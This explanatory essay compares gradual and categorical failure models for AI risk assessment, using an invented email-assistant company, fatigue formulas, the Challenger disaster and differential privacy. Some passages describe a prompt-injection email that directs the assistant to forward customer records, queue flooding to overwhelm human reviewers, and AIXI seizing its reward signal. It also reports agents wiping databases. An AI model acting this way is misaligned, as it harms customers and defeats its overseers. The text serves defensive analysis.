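# Gradual and categorical models of failure in AI risk management

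## What the two models say

In risk management, a model of failure describes how a system goes from working to broken. Engineers use such models to decide what to measure, where to put protection and when to shut a machine down, and people who assess AI systems have borrowed them. Two of these models often lead to different advice. In the gradual model, damage or load adds up, and the system fails when the total crosses a threshold. In the categorical model, the outcome is a product of several conditions, so the system fails if any one of them is zero, however good the others are.

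Both ideas are older than modern AI. The standard formula for each comes from reliability engineering, the study of how long machines keep working. One was developed for metal fatigue and the other for wartime missiles. Computer security specialists reason categorically when they look for the one weakness that would expose a whole system. In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, describes catastrophes that build up from many minor events and also warns that multiplicative processes can produce rare, extreme ones.

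### One assistant, two ways to fail

Consider an invented company that runs an AI assistant on its customer mailbox. The assistant reads incoming email, looks up customer records and sends messages. When a draft reply scores low on an automatic check, the software holds it in a queue until a member of staff has read it. (All figures about this company are invented.)

Suppose 120 drafts enter the queue each working day and the reviewers clear 100, so the backlog grows by 20 a day. The company has promised customers an answer within four days, so the threshold is 400 drafts, which is four days' work. The backlog reaches that threshold after 20 working days, and no particular draft causes the failure. After 10 days, the backlog is 200, still 200 below the threshold. If a manager then hires someone who can clear another 30 drafts a day, the backlog will shrink by 10 a day.

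Now suppose that an employee pastes the customer database password into a public document, and that the password alone is enough to log in. A stranger finds it and copies every record. Nothing had built up beforehand. An empty review queue, a better assistant or more careful reviewers would not have prevented this, because the stranger bypasses all of them. Hiring three more reviewers the next morning would not make the records any less exposed.

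### Damage that adds up

In its general form the gradual model needs only a list of contributions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and a threshold $T$. The system fails when

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n \geq T.$$

The best-known use of the gradual model concerns metal fatigue. A part under repeated loading develops a crack, which grows slightly with each cycle until it reaches a critical size and the part suddenly breaks. "Gradual" therefore describes how the cause develops, and the break itself can be instant. An axle that snaps without visible warning may still have failed gradually, so the suddenness of an accident is poor evidence about which model fits it.

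Real parts carry light loads and heavy loads in some mixture, and an engineer needs a common unit for adding them. The Palmgren-Miner rule takes the unit to be a fraction of the part's life. If a part would survive $N_i$ cycles at load level $i$ and has undergone $n_i$ of them, it has used up $n_i/N_i$ of its life at that level. As Mines Albi's *Fatigue damage* puts the rule, the fractions simply add, and fracture occurs when they reach one:

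$$D = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i} = 1.$$

Suppose a bracket survives 10,000 heavy cycles or 1,000,000 light ones. After 5,000 heavy and 300,000 light cycles, its damage is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which leaves enough life for 2,000 more heavy cycles or 200,000 more light ones. Siemens' *Calculating Damage with Miner's Rule* gives an example in which a part has a damage total of 0.83 and still holds. One more large cycle raises the total to 1.08, and the part fails. The same cycle would have used up only about a quarter of a new part's life, so the earlier damage explains most of the failure.

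The rule goes back to Palmgren's 1924 work on ball bearings. According to Inspectioneering's *FFS Forum Miner's Rule A Primer on Linear Damage Accumulation* (2023), it was little known outside the bearing industry until Miner's 1945 paper brought it into general use. Hashin showed that it is a special case of a more general theory of cumulative damage, and calls it the simplest assumption available. But Manson and Halford (1985), in *Re-examination of Cumulative Fatigue Damage Analysis*, report that its predictions are often unconservative, meaning that parts break sooner than the rule predicts.

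One reason is that the order of the loads matters, and a plain sum has no place for order. Parts that carry heavy loads first and light loads afterwards usually fail with a total below one, while parts that carry them in the opposite order fail with a total above one. To capture this, Manson and Halford replaced the straight line with a curve for each load level. In their single-term version, a part that has used the fraction $n_1/N_1$ of its life at one level has this much of its life left at another:

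$$\frac{n_2}{N_2} = 1 - \left(\frac{n_1}{N_1}\right)^{(N_1/N_2)^{0.4}}$$

If a heavy load breaks a part in 1,000 cycles and a light load breaks it in 100,000, the Palmgren-Miner rule predicts that 500 heavy cycles leave half of the light-load life. Manson and Halford's curve predicts that they leave about a tenth. In the opposite order, the curve predicts that 50,000 light cycles leave almost 99% of the heavy-load life. An early explanation for such departures from the rule was that a crack has to form and then grow, and that these two stages take up different shares of the part's life at different loads. Manson and Halford fitted their curve to tests with two load levels, and they caution that engineers still have to check the method against more complicated load histories.

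This doesn't sink the gradual model, which requires a running total and a threshold but does not require every contribution to count the same at every moment. It does mean that someone who adopts the model has to justify the way of adding. The company's count of drafts is a simplification of just this kind: 40 angry complaints take longer to check than 40 changes of address, and tired reviewers may work more slowly on the same load. (A backlog also differs from a crack in that it shrinks when people work on it.)

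### Conditions that multiply

For the categorical model, give each condition a value $x_i$ of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome is

$$S = x_1 \times x_2 \times \dots \times x_n,$$

which equals 1 only if every condition holds. An assessor rarely knows the values in advance and has to work with probabilities. If the conditions are independent, so that the state of one gives no information about the others, the probabilities multiply in the same way. Reliability engineers call this Lusser's law: the reliability of a chain of independent parts, all of which must work, is the product of the reliabilities of the parts.

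The law came out of an expensive puzzle. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that the first ten of Germany's V-1 missiles were all failures, although the builders had tried to use high-quality parts and had paid close attention to detail. The missiles exploded on the launching pad or came down early, in the English Channel. Robert Lusser, whom the group called in as a consultant, derived the product law, and the law accounts for the puzzle. With 100 parts that each work 99% of the time,

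$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so the missile fails nearly two times in three without containing a single bad part. If one of the 100 has a reliability of 0, the product is 0.

According to a book chapter hosted by Technocrazed, the designers had before that assumed the missile was as reliable as its weakest part and then, when that proved too optimistic, as reliable as the average of its parts. The chapter is a weak source for the history, but the two mistakes are worth distinguishing because an assessor of an AI system can make either. A scorecard for the email company might list ten safety conditions, all of which must hold for the records to be safe. If nine score 1 and the secrecy of the password scores 0, the average is 0.9, which looks like a good mark, but the product is 0. The weakest-link rule also gives 0 here, which is correct. But it fails for the missile, giving 0.99 instead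 of 0.37, because it ignores the way many small imperfections compound.

APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities* applies the same law to computer services, where a request must pass through a series of components, any of which can stop it. A component whose failure brings down the whole service is called a single point of failure, and in a pure chain every component is one.

The figure of 0.37 depends entirely on the assumption that the parts fail independently. If all 100 parts always failed together, the system would work 99% of the time. If their failures never overlapped, it would never work, because one part would be failing on every occasion. An engineer who knows only that each part has a reliability of 0.99 can therefore place the reliability of the whole anywhere between 0 and 0.99. The categorical model's main lesson, that a system fails if one necessary condition is certain to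 fail, doesn't require any assumption about independence, so it is more secure than the percentages that people calculate with the model.

### The product works in both directions

If safety requires every one of several conditions to hold, it can be modelled as the product of those conditions, so a single zero means safety fails. An attack that requires several conditions can be modelled the same way, which means defenders can stop it by reducing any one of them to zero.

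Suppose a stranger emails the company a message with hidden instructions to forward customer records to the stranger's own address. The attack works only if the text reaches the assistant, the assistant treats it as an instruction, the assistant can open the records, and it can send mail to an address the stranger chooses. If we give these steps invented probabilities of 1, 0.02, 1 and 1, the attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, and the stranger can try again. Better training might lower the 0.02 to 0.01 and halve the risk. The company could instead have the mail server block any address that isn't already on file for a customer. If that restriction never fails, the last probability is 0, so the attack's chance of success is also 0, even without better training.

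*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses a similar structure for risk in general: Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability. One of its examples is a data leak through an outside supplier. A company can choose more trustworthy suppliers (less hazard), keep them out of the rooms where it stores sensitive data (less exposure), or encrypt the data so that a copy is useless to them (less vulnerability). Perfect encryption would make up for an untrustworthy supplier with full access. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that the "×" only marks interaction, so the equation should not be used to calculate exact percentages. They also hold that real-world systems cannot reach zero risk, partly because of adversaries and dangers that nobody has thought of. A claimed zero therefore needs checking, which in the mail server example means testing whether the server really refuses every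 unlisted address.

Even a true zero stops only the attack whose conditions it belongs to. The restriction on outgoing mail does nothing about the leaked password, since a stranger who logs in to the database has no need of the assistant. If $a_{rj}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of route $r$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the two directions fit into one expression:

$$\text{Safe} = \prod_{r} \Big( 1 - \prod_{j} a_{rj} \Big)$$

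The inner product describes a single attack, and one absent condition makes it 0. The outer product describes the safety of the whole system, and one complete attack makes it 0, so the defender has to remove at least one condition from every attack. People who disagree about whether "one zero decides it" is good or bad news often have different products in mind.

### What logarithms show

The two models look like opposites, but a little algebra turns one into the other. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Give each part a cost $c_i = -\ln r_i$, where $r_i$ is its reliability, and Lusser's law becomes

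$$-\ln R = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n.$$

A perfect part costs nothing, and the cost rises as the part gets worse.

| Reliability of one part | Cost | Equivalent number of parts at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | about 69 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | about 229 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | about 687 |
| 0 | infinite | no number is enough |

In these units, the product of the reliabilities behaves like damage that accumulates toward a threshold. If a system must be at least 90% reliable, the damage from its parts can total at most 0.105. Ten parts at 0.99 stay within that limit, but eleven exceed it. Better parts can also make up for worse ones. If one part in the chain of 100 slips from 0.99 to 0.95, making about four of the others perfect restores the old reliability. An assessor's choice of model hardly matters for a short chain of good parts.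 Adding the failure rates of ten parts at 0.99 gives 10%, and multiplying their reliabilities gives a failure rate of 9.6%.

The equivalence breaks down at the bottom of the table. The negative log of a part's reliability can't fall below zero, so improving the other parts can only offset so much. In the chain of 100, making the other 99 parts perfect lowers the total by about 1.0, but a part that drops to 0.3 adds 1.2. No improvement elsewhere can then bring the system back to 0.37, because a chain can never be more reliable than its worst part. At a reliability of exactly 0, the negative log is infinite and no improvement elsewhere can offset it. The models therefore differ most when a factor can reach zero or come close to it, and in this example 0.3 is close enough.

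The same algebra applies to attacks, where the defender wants a large drop in the chance of success. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", with $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$ for a success probability $p$, so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Suppose an attack has to get past two safeguards and each stops 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both, so their nines add up to two. The nines don't add this way if there is a shared failure, where one cause defeats both safeguards at once. They also don't add when a system needs all of its parts. Each part in the chain of 100 has two nines, but the whole chain has about a fifth of a nine.

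Logarithms also explain the extreme events described in Hendrycks's textbook. When many small independent influences add up, no single one matters much and the totals cluster around an average. If the influences multiply instead, their logarithms add up and cluster, but the results themselves can span several orders of magnitude. Hendrycks contrasts quantities like human height, where the total depends on the whole group, with quantities like musicians' revenue, where a few extreme cases make up most of the total.

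Both models can apply to a single accident. Hendrycks describes a race between AI developers in which one company saves money on information security, a powerful AI leaks as a result, and someone with malicious intent obtains it. Such savings can build up over years before they remove a condition that safety depended on. At the email company, safety depends on a person checking every doubtful message, and that condition could fail within a month. Once the backlog passes 400, reviewers under pressure may start to approve drafts without reading them, so the queue gets shorter while almost no doubtful messages are checked.

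## Deciding which model fits a risk

An assessor has to choose a model for each risk, meaning each separate way a particular harm could happen. It makes little sense to ask whether the email company's assistant as a whole fails gradually or categorically, because the company has both an overfull queue and an exposed password. Four questions help with the choice. Their answers can conflict, and an assessor should then keep them separate, because a load that builds up slowly in ordinary use can build up in an afternoon if someone causes it deliberately.

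### Can strength in one place make up for weakness in another?

The gradual model fits a risk when good performance in one part of a system can make up for poor performance in another. In a review queue, for example, a fast reviewer makes up for a slow one, and a quiet Friday makes up for a busy Monday. A leaked password fits the categorical model because nothing else in the system can make up for it. In a doubtful case, the test is whether the harm can still happen when one part fails completely and every other part works perfectly. If it can, that part is a safety condition and the categorical model fits.

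People who use a scorecard often adopt a model of failure without first considering whether it fits the risk. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), which deals with indices of wellbeing, points out that an ordinary average assumes full substitutability, so a surplus in one dimension can completely offset a deficit in another. An average also treats hard limits as if they could be traded against other goods. The scorecard that gave the email company 0.9 despite its exposed password relied on both assumptions.

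The average belongs to a family of formulas called the generalised mean. For positive scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

The exponent $p$ sets how far strengths compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula is the ordinary average. Lowering $p$ gives the weak scores more influence, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score, whatever the others are. At $p = 0$ the formula breaks down, since it would require dividing 1 by 0, but it has a limit there. For $p$ near 0, $x^p$ is approximately $1 + p \ln x$, so

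$$M_p \approx \left(1 + \frac{p}{n}\sum_i \ln x_i\right)^{1/p} \to \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln x_i\right) = (x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n)^{1/n}.$$

This limit is the geometric mean. It averages the logarithms of the scores and then converts the result back.

Suppose the email company rates its assistant from 0 to 1 on accuracy, politeness, speed and resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the assistant reads. Suppose also that the assistant scores 0.9 on the first three and 0.1 on the last. The company can either raise each of the three high scores to 1 or raise the low one to 0.4. Either option adds 0.3 to the total score.

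| Exponent | Name | Score now | Strong scores raised to 1 | Weak score raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Averaging the scores gives a manager no reason to prefer improving a weak score over improving a strong one by the same amount. Under the geometric mean, if the strong score is nine times the weak one, a small gain on the weak score raises the result about nine times as much as the same gain on the strong one. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, uses the geometric mean for this reason. In its example, two systems both average 0.6, but the one that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 has a geometric mean of 0.600, while the one that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05 has a geometric mean of 0.335. *VAHBench* rejects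 using only the lowest score because that would ignore every improvement outside the worst dimension.

The right exponent depends on the harm. If the company is worried about losing customers to poor service, accurate answers may well make up for slow ones, so a combined score near the average will work. If it is worried about prompt injection, politeness doesn't help, and the first three scores don't belong in the calculation. Changing the exponent won't fix a scorecard that mixes the two harms.

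An exponent of 0 marks the border between the gradual and categorical models. If the weak score drops from 0.1 to 0, the average is still 0.68, and the generalised mean with an exponent of 0.5 is still 0.51. With any exponent of 0 or below, the mean approaches 0 as the weak score does, as the categorical model requires. However, the geometric mean, which has an exponent of 0, is not a probability of success. The chain of 100 missile parts at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.99 but a reliability of 0.37, because taking the root undoes the compounding.

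Zeros also cause a practical problem, which software usually handles by replacing them with a tiny positive number. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses ten ability scores that Hendrycks and others published for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of that year. It gives their average as 58% and their geometric mean as 16%. But GPT-5 scored 0% on storing long-term memories, so the true geometric mean was 0, and Fourati got 16% only by replacing the zero with a floor of $10^{-6}$. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, has a floor of $10^{-9}$. With one zero among ten scores, a floor a thousand times lower divides the geometric mean by $1000^{1/10}$, or about 2, so Fourati's 16% would have been about 8%. Readers of such figures should check whether any score was zero and what replaced it.

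Fourati avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging the results for exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. That may be reasonable for general ability, where nobody knows how far one skill makes up for another. For a single risk, the mechanism usually determines how far one factor can make up for another, and averaging over exponents would obscure this. Comparing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean is still an easy check. As *The Token Efficiency Index* observes, a large gap between them shows that a good arithmetic mean depends on strong scores compensating for a weak one.

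### Is one event enough?

Every failure has a last event, so finding one does not show which model fits. An assessor should ask whether the same event would have caused the failure on the system's first day. The load cycle that broke the part in the Siemens example would not have broken a new part, and an empty queue can take one more draft. The leaked password, however, would have exposed the records even on the day the company opened.

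Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recounts a real case in his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Companies were sending customers automated messages, such as notices of flight delays, from a made-up address at donotreply.com, a domain none of them controlled. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive mail sent there, including bounced messages that contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Sending twice as many messages beforehand would not have brought the failure any closer, because a single registration was enough to cause it.

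Repeated risks are harder to classify because they can look like accumulating damage. In the invented example, each hostile email has a 2% chance of fooling the assistant. The chance that at least one succeeds rises as more emails arrive, but if the assistant carries nothing over from one email to the next, the hundredth is exactly as dangerous as the first. The 2% is a per-use risk, the probability that a single task, query or run ends in the failure. Rest or repair can reduce accumulated damage but not a per-use risk.

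An assessor with enough records can tell gradual from categorical failure by comparing systems with long and short histories. If the older systems fail more often per use, something is probably accumulating. The accumulation can be outside the system. For example, an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise the failure rate even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Does partial failure give a reliable warning?

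The gradual model is useful only if someone can see the damage before it reaches the threshold and knows roughly what it means. The company's queue meets this condition because a manager can count the drafts every morning and compare the total with the limit. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, which killed all seven people on board, involved a calculation that looked much the same.

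The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced it to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. The seals relied on rubber O-rings. On earlier flights, gas had eaten into some O-rings (erosion) and had also leaked past rings (blow-by). In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman describes how officials argued after flight 51-C, on which the erosion had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only once it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

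In the terms of the gradual model, the threshold was one radius, the damage was a third of a radius, and the margin was the remaining two thirds. The subtraction is correct. Feynman's objection was that the design did not allow the rings to erode at all. He compared them to a bridge that engineers have built to carry three times its expected load. The extra strength is there for unexpected loads and hidden flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. (A backlog of 200 drafts is different, because the company expected a backlog and set its limit with one in mind.)

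Past erosion was also a poor guide to the next flight. It varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody understood, so the worst case so far did not limit how bad the next one could be. Officials relied on a formula in which erosion rose with the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent fitted to data. Feynman noted that some data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half. A predicted erosion of a third of a radius was therefore compatible with an actual erosion of two thirds, which would cut the safety factor from 3 to 1.5 even without allowing for the unpredictable strength of the gas jet. Blow-by had also shown that a ring might fail with little or no erosion, so erosion measurements missed part of the danger.

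The erosion figures did not account for the effect of cold weather. The Presidential Commission found that Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the rocket motors, first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), and that its managers then reversed that advice over the continuing opposition of their engineers. The people who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the engineers' opposition. Teitel, writing for History.com, gives the temperature on the launch pad that morning as 36°F (2°C). Rubber loses its elasticity near freezing, which Feynman demonstrated by twisting a small O-ring, dipping it in ice water and showing that it kept its twisted shape. A ring that can't spring back can't seal the joint properly, however little of it has eroded, so an erosion margin of two thirds of a radius could not make up for the loss of flexibility.

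According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Thiokol's engineers had been discussing the shuttle's booster joints for years before the Challenger accident, especially how they behaved in the cold. Managers had the same facts but treated each safe return as evidence that the risk was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving one shot doesn't make the next one safer. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, which is equivalent to launching one every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. The working engineers' estimates were around 1 in 100. Past flights supported the engineers' view that the risk was much higher, since a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets.

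Feynman thought a gradual analysis could sometimes be valid despite visible damage. Inspectors had found cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts any such crack as a failure, but the shuttle programme came to count only a broken blade. It reasoned that inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, and that an uncracked blade would last the mission. Feynman conceded that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and no blade had broken. But he doubted that anyone knew cracks always grow slowly enough. The FAA was considering rules that would give credit for the time between crack and fracture, but only for thoroughly tested materials, with known models and within a known range of experience. The shuttle's engines met none of those requirements.

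The blades also show how infrequent inspection makes a limit uncertain. NASA set the maximum running time at 1,375 seconds of full power because that was when inspectors had found the earliest cracks. But the last inspection without cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the blades could have cracked at any time in between. Some later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organisation come to accept departures from a rule as normal. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. In his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, he argues that makers of agents repeat the shuttle managers' error when they mistake the absence of successful attacks for security.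 He writes that language models don't follow instructions consistently, so other software should check their output before it has any effect. Companies skip these checks as a temporary shortcut, which becomes standard because the system keeps working.

Rehberger's comparison covers mishaps and the absence of attacks, which should be treated as different kinds of evidence. The mishaps he lists, in which agents formatted hard drives or wiped a production database, resemble O-ring erosion because the design didn't allow for them and the next one could be worse. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than even a run of safe shuttle flights, because each flight tested the joint, while a system that nobody has tried to attack hasn't been tested. Willison (2025), in a post about the essay, worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused headline-grabbing economic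 harm.

Suppose reviewers at the email company catch two drafts in one month that contain another customer's home address. If the company designed the assistant never to mix up customers' records, both drafts are failures by Feynman's argument, even though a manager could take the catches as proof that the reviews work. The company needs to know why the assistant made these errors before it relies on reviewers, who get tired, to catch another.

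### Does an adversary choose where to strike?

Take the scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 again, and let them now stand for four entrances to a system and the share of break-in attempts that each one stops. If attempts arrive at random, the defences stop 70% of them, which is the ordinary average. An adversary who knows the system tries only the weak entrance, and the defences stop 10%, which is the minimum. The entrances are the same in both cases, but the exponent that describes them has gone from 1 to minus infinity. An adversary can therefore overturn the answer to the question about compensation. (One with only partial knowledge of the system will land somewhere in between.)

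*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* has a more extreme example. A program that reads one kilobyte at a time can receive $2^{8000}$ different inputs, or about $10^{2400}$. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, the first misbehaviour would take about $10^{2291}$ seconds to appear, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Someone who understands the program may still be able to construct such an input directly, even though random testing would have found no failures.

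Yudkowsky adds that the hostility matters less than the search, because any process that selects for rare bad inputs has the same effect. He recommends making a system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. For example, a programmer worried about a stolen password file can store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password but not recover it. This is safer than hiding the file better, because the passwords' safety no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

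Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* extends this way of thinking to the AI itself. He grants that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but he thinks that is far from certain. A powerful AI would search for the best way to satisfy its goal, and if the goal contains a mistake, the search is likely to find it. His main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that people would train it by controlling the signal. Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI, working exactly as specified, could get more reward by seizing control of the signal from them.

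Yudkowsky also draws a logical contrast between building a bridge and securing a computer. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up. A security engineer needs one that survives every attack the opponent can think of:

$$\exists d : \text{Stands}(d) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \exists d\ \forall a : \text{Survives}(d, a).$$

The second is harder to achieve and harder to confirm, since surviving every attack so far doesn't prove that the next will fail. Yudkowsky treats AI safety as a security problem, and he doubts that people could win a security contest against something much smarter than they are. He therefore argues that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm.

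Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison with computer security in 2023. He argued that ordinarily nobody is looking for flaws in the methods that give a model its values. A security product that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none, because attackers adapt. Pope considers a training method that gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time very close to a full solution, because the training process won't change in order to defeat it. He accepts that users attack models, as they did with ChatGPT, but says that the users, not the model, are searching for flaws. A badly misaligned AI would also be an adversary, but in his view that possibility doesn't make the present work adversarial, and a model that has not yet become misaligned calls for reliability rather than security.

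Pope and Yudkowsky mean different things by "adversary". Pope means an agent that adapts to the defence, and he doesn't count training as one. Yudkowsky counts any strong enough search, even one without hostile intent. Their disagreement therefore comes down to whether training, or the trained model, searches hard for ways to score well that its designers would reject. Pope thinks the idea that either does is mostly a misconception, because rewards shape how a model thinks without making it seek reward. AIXI is poor evidence against him, because it maximises reward by definition and nobody has trained it.

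Pope's 99% may still be too low, because by his own account a bad enough failure creates an adversary, and one such failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If developers trained 100 models with such a method and the failures were independent, the chance that all 100 came out well would be 0.37, the same as for the missile. Pope would reply that developers can improve on 99% by having several training runs check one another, but this helps only if the runs don't all fail together. His view also allows for failures that aren't catastrophic. The dispute remains open, and an assessor who agrees with Pope about training should still plan for a model that turns out badly.

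The email company's case is much less disputed. Strangers write to the assistant, some of them may want the customer records, and they can try again after each refusal, so both men would call them adversaries. They can also exploit the queue, which looked like a purely gradual risk. At 200 drafts, the queue appears to have ten working days left, but only if the backlog keeps growing at its usual rate. An attacker who wants the reviewers to stop reading can send 200 strange emails in one afternoon, followed by the actual attack.

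## Setting limits and margins for failure that builds up

A flood of 200 strange emails in one afternoon needs a defence of its own, such as a daily cap on how many messages from unknown senders can enter the queue. Most of the load on the reviewers isn't hostile, though, and it grows slowly enough to plan for. The planning takes five steps:

1. Choose the quantity that accumulates, in a unit that makes the contributions comparable.
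2. Find the threshold at which the system fails, or set one as a matter of policy.
3. Measure the present total and how fast it is growing.
4. Estimate how long the countermeasures take, and count back from the threshold to the action level, where work on them has to start.
5. Write down what resets the total, if anything does.

### Working out when to act

Suppose the email company has grown. Its reviewers now check flagged actions of every kind, record look-ups as well as drafts, and can clear 400 a day. The software flags 250 a day, and that number rises by 5% a month. Hiring and training new reviewers takes four months. (All of these figures are invented.)

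The backlog seems the obvious quantity to watch, because a long backlog is what breaks the promise to answer within four days. But the reviewers have capacity to spare, so the backlog will stay near zero for months and give no warning. The number of flagged actions per day is more useful because it is already rising. Its threshold is 400, the most that the reviewers can clear. If the load is $L_0$ today and grows by a fraction $g$ each month, it reaches the threshold $T$ after

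$$t = \frac{\ln(T/L_0)}{\ln(1+g)} = \frac{\ln(400/250)}{\ln 1.05} \approx 9.6 \text{ months}.$$

For the action level, divide the threshold by the growth that will take place during the lead time $\tau$, which here is the four months of hiring:

$$A = \frac{T}{(1+g)^{\tau}} = \frac{400}{1.05^4} \approx 329 \text{ a day}.$$

The load will get there in about 5.6 months. (If it rose by a fixed number $r$ each month instead of a fixed percentage, the action level would be $T - r\tau$.)

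A manager who waits for a backlog to appear before hiring will be too late. Once the load passes 400 actions a day, the backlog grows by only about 210 actions in the first month, assuming 21 working days. Growth then speeds up, and the backlog reaches 1,600 actions, or four days' work, after about 2.7 months. If hiring started on the day the load passed 400, about 3,500 actions would be waiting when the new reviewers arrived.

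The action level is sensitive to the estimates behind it:

| Growth per month | Hiring time | Load reaches 400 after | Start hiring at | Time left before hiring must start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 9.6 months | 329 a day | 5.6 months |
| 5% | 6 months | 9.6 months | 298 a day | 3.6 months |
| 8% | 4 months | 6.1 months | 294 a day | 2.1 months |
| 8% | 6 months | 6.1 months | 252 a day | about 3 days |

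Neither 8% growth nor a six-month hiring process would be very surprising, and together they use up almost all of the slack. The margin is 150 flagged actions a day in every row, so the manager can't judge from the margin alone whether to worry. But if the company hires today and growth turns out to be 5%, the new reviewers will arrive 5.6 months before anyone needs them. The manager has to weigh their wages for those months against the harm a backlog would do.

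Hiring raises the threshold but doesn't reduce the load. A quarter more reviewers would lift capacity from 400 to 500, and at 5% monthly growth the load would fill the extra capacity in 4.6 months. That is barely longer than the hiring took, so the next round would have to start about two weeks after the new reviewers arrived. Cutting false alarms by a fifth would also delay the overload by 4.6 months. When the load grows by a steady percentage, any one-off improvement delays the overload by a fixed amount of time, so the company would have to keep making improvements unless the growth slowed.

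### A budget for privacy

The gradual model also applies in computer security, where differential privacy is the standard example. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. Someone who asks a question about a database gets an answer with random noise added. Let $M$ be the procedure that adds the noise, let $D$ and $D'$ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let $S$ be any set of possible answers. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if always

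$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's record can make an answer at most 1.11 times as likely as it would be without that record. A common way to protect a count is to add noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the published count is off by 10 on average. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy and less accurate answers.

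A second answer can multiply the ratio by another $e^{\varepsilon}$, and a third by another. Since the factors multiply, their exponents add, and the database has a running total:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k.$$

Suppose the email company lets outside analysts ask for counts of its customers' complaints. It sets a budget of 1, and each count uses 0.1 of it, so the software stops answering after ten counts. The table shows what this total allows an observer to conclude if they started out 50% sure that a certain person was in the data.

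| Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest possible ratio | Observer's certainty rises to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 1.1 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 12 | about 163,000 | over 99.999% |

A privacy budget is a policy choice about how much exposure is acceptable. Nothing suddenly fails when the budget rises from 1 to 1.1, whereas a crack in an axle has a critical size whether or not anyone sets a limit. An assessor should therefore ask who chose the budget and why, since no experiment could have found the number.

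The plain sum is also a worst case, so it errs on the safe side, unlike the Palmgren-Miner rule for metal fatigue. More careful accounting can prove a smaller total if one accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 answers at 0.01 each, the plain sum is 10, but a standard theorem gives about 1.8 with a failure probability of one in a million.

Unlike the review queue, the budget works even against an adversary, because the guarantee covers every possible question, including the ones an adversary would pick. They can use up the budget in an afternoon but can't learn more than the total allows.

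Nobody can take back a published answer, so the total never resets, and a new budget is justified only for new data. If the company restores the budget every month while the same records stay in the database, the total reaches 12 after a year, and the guarantee is then almost worthless.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

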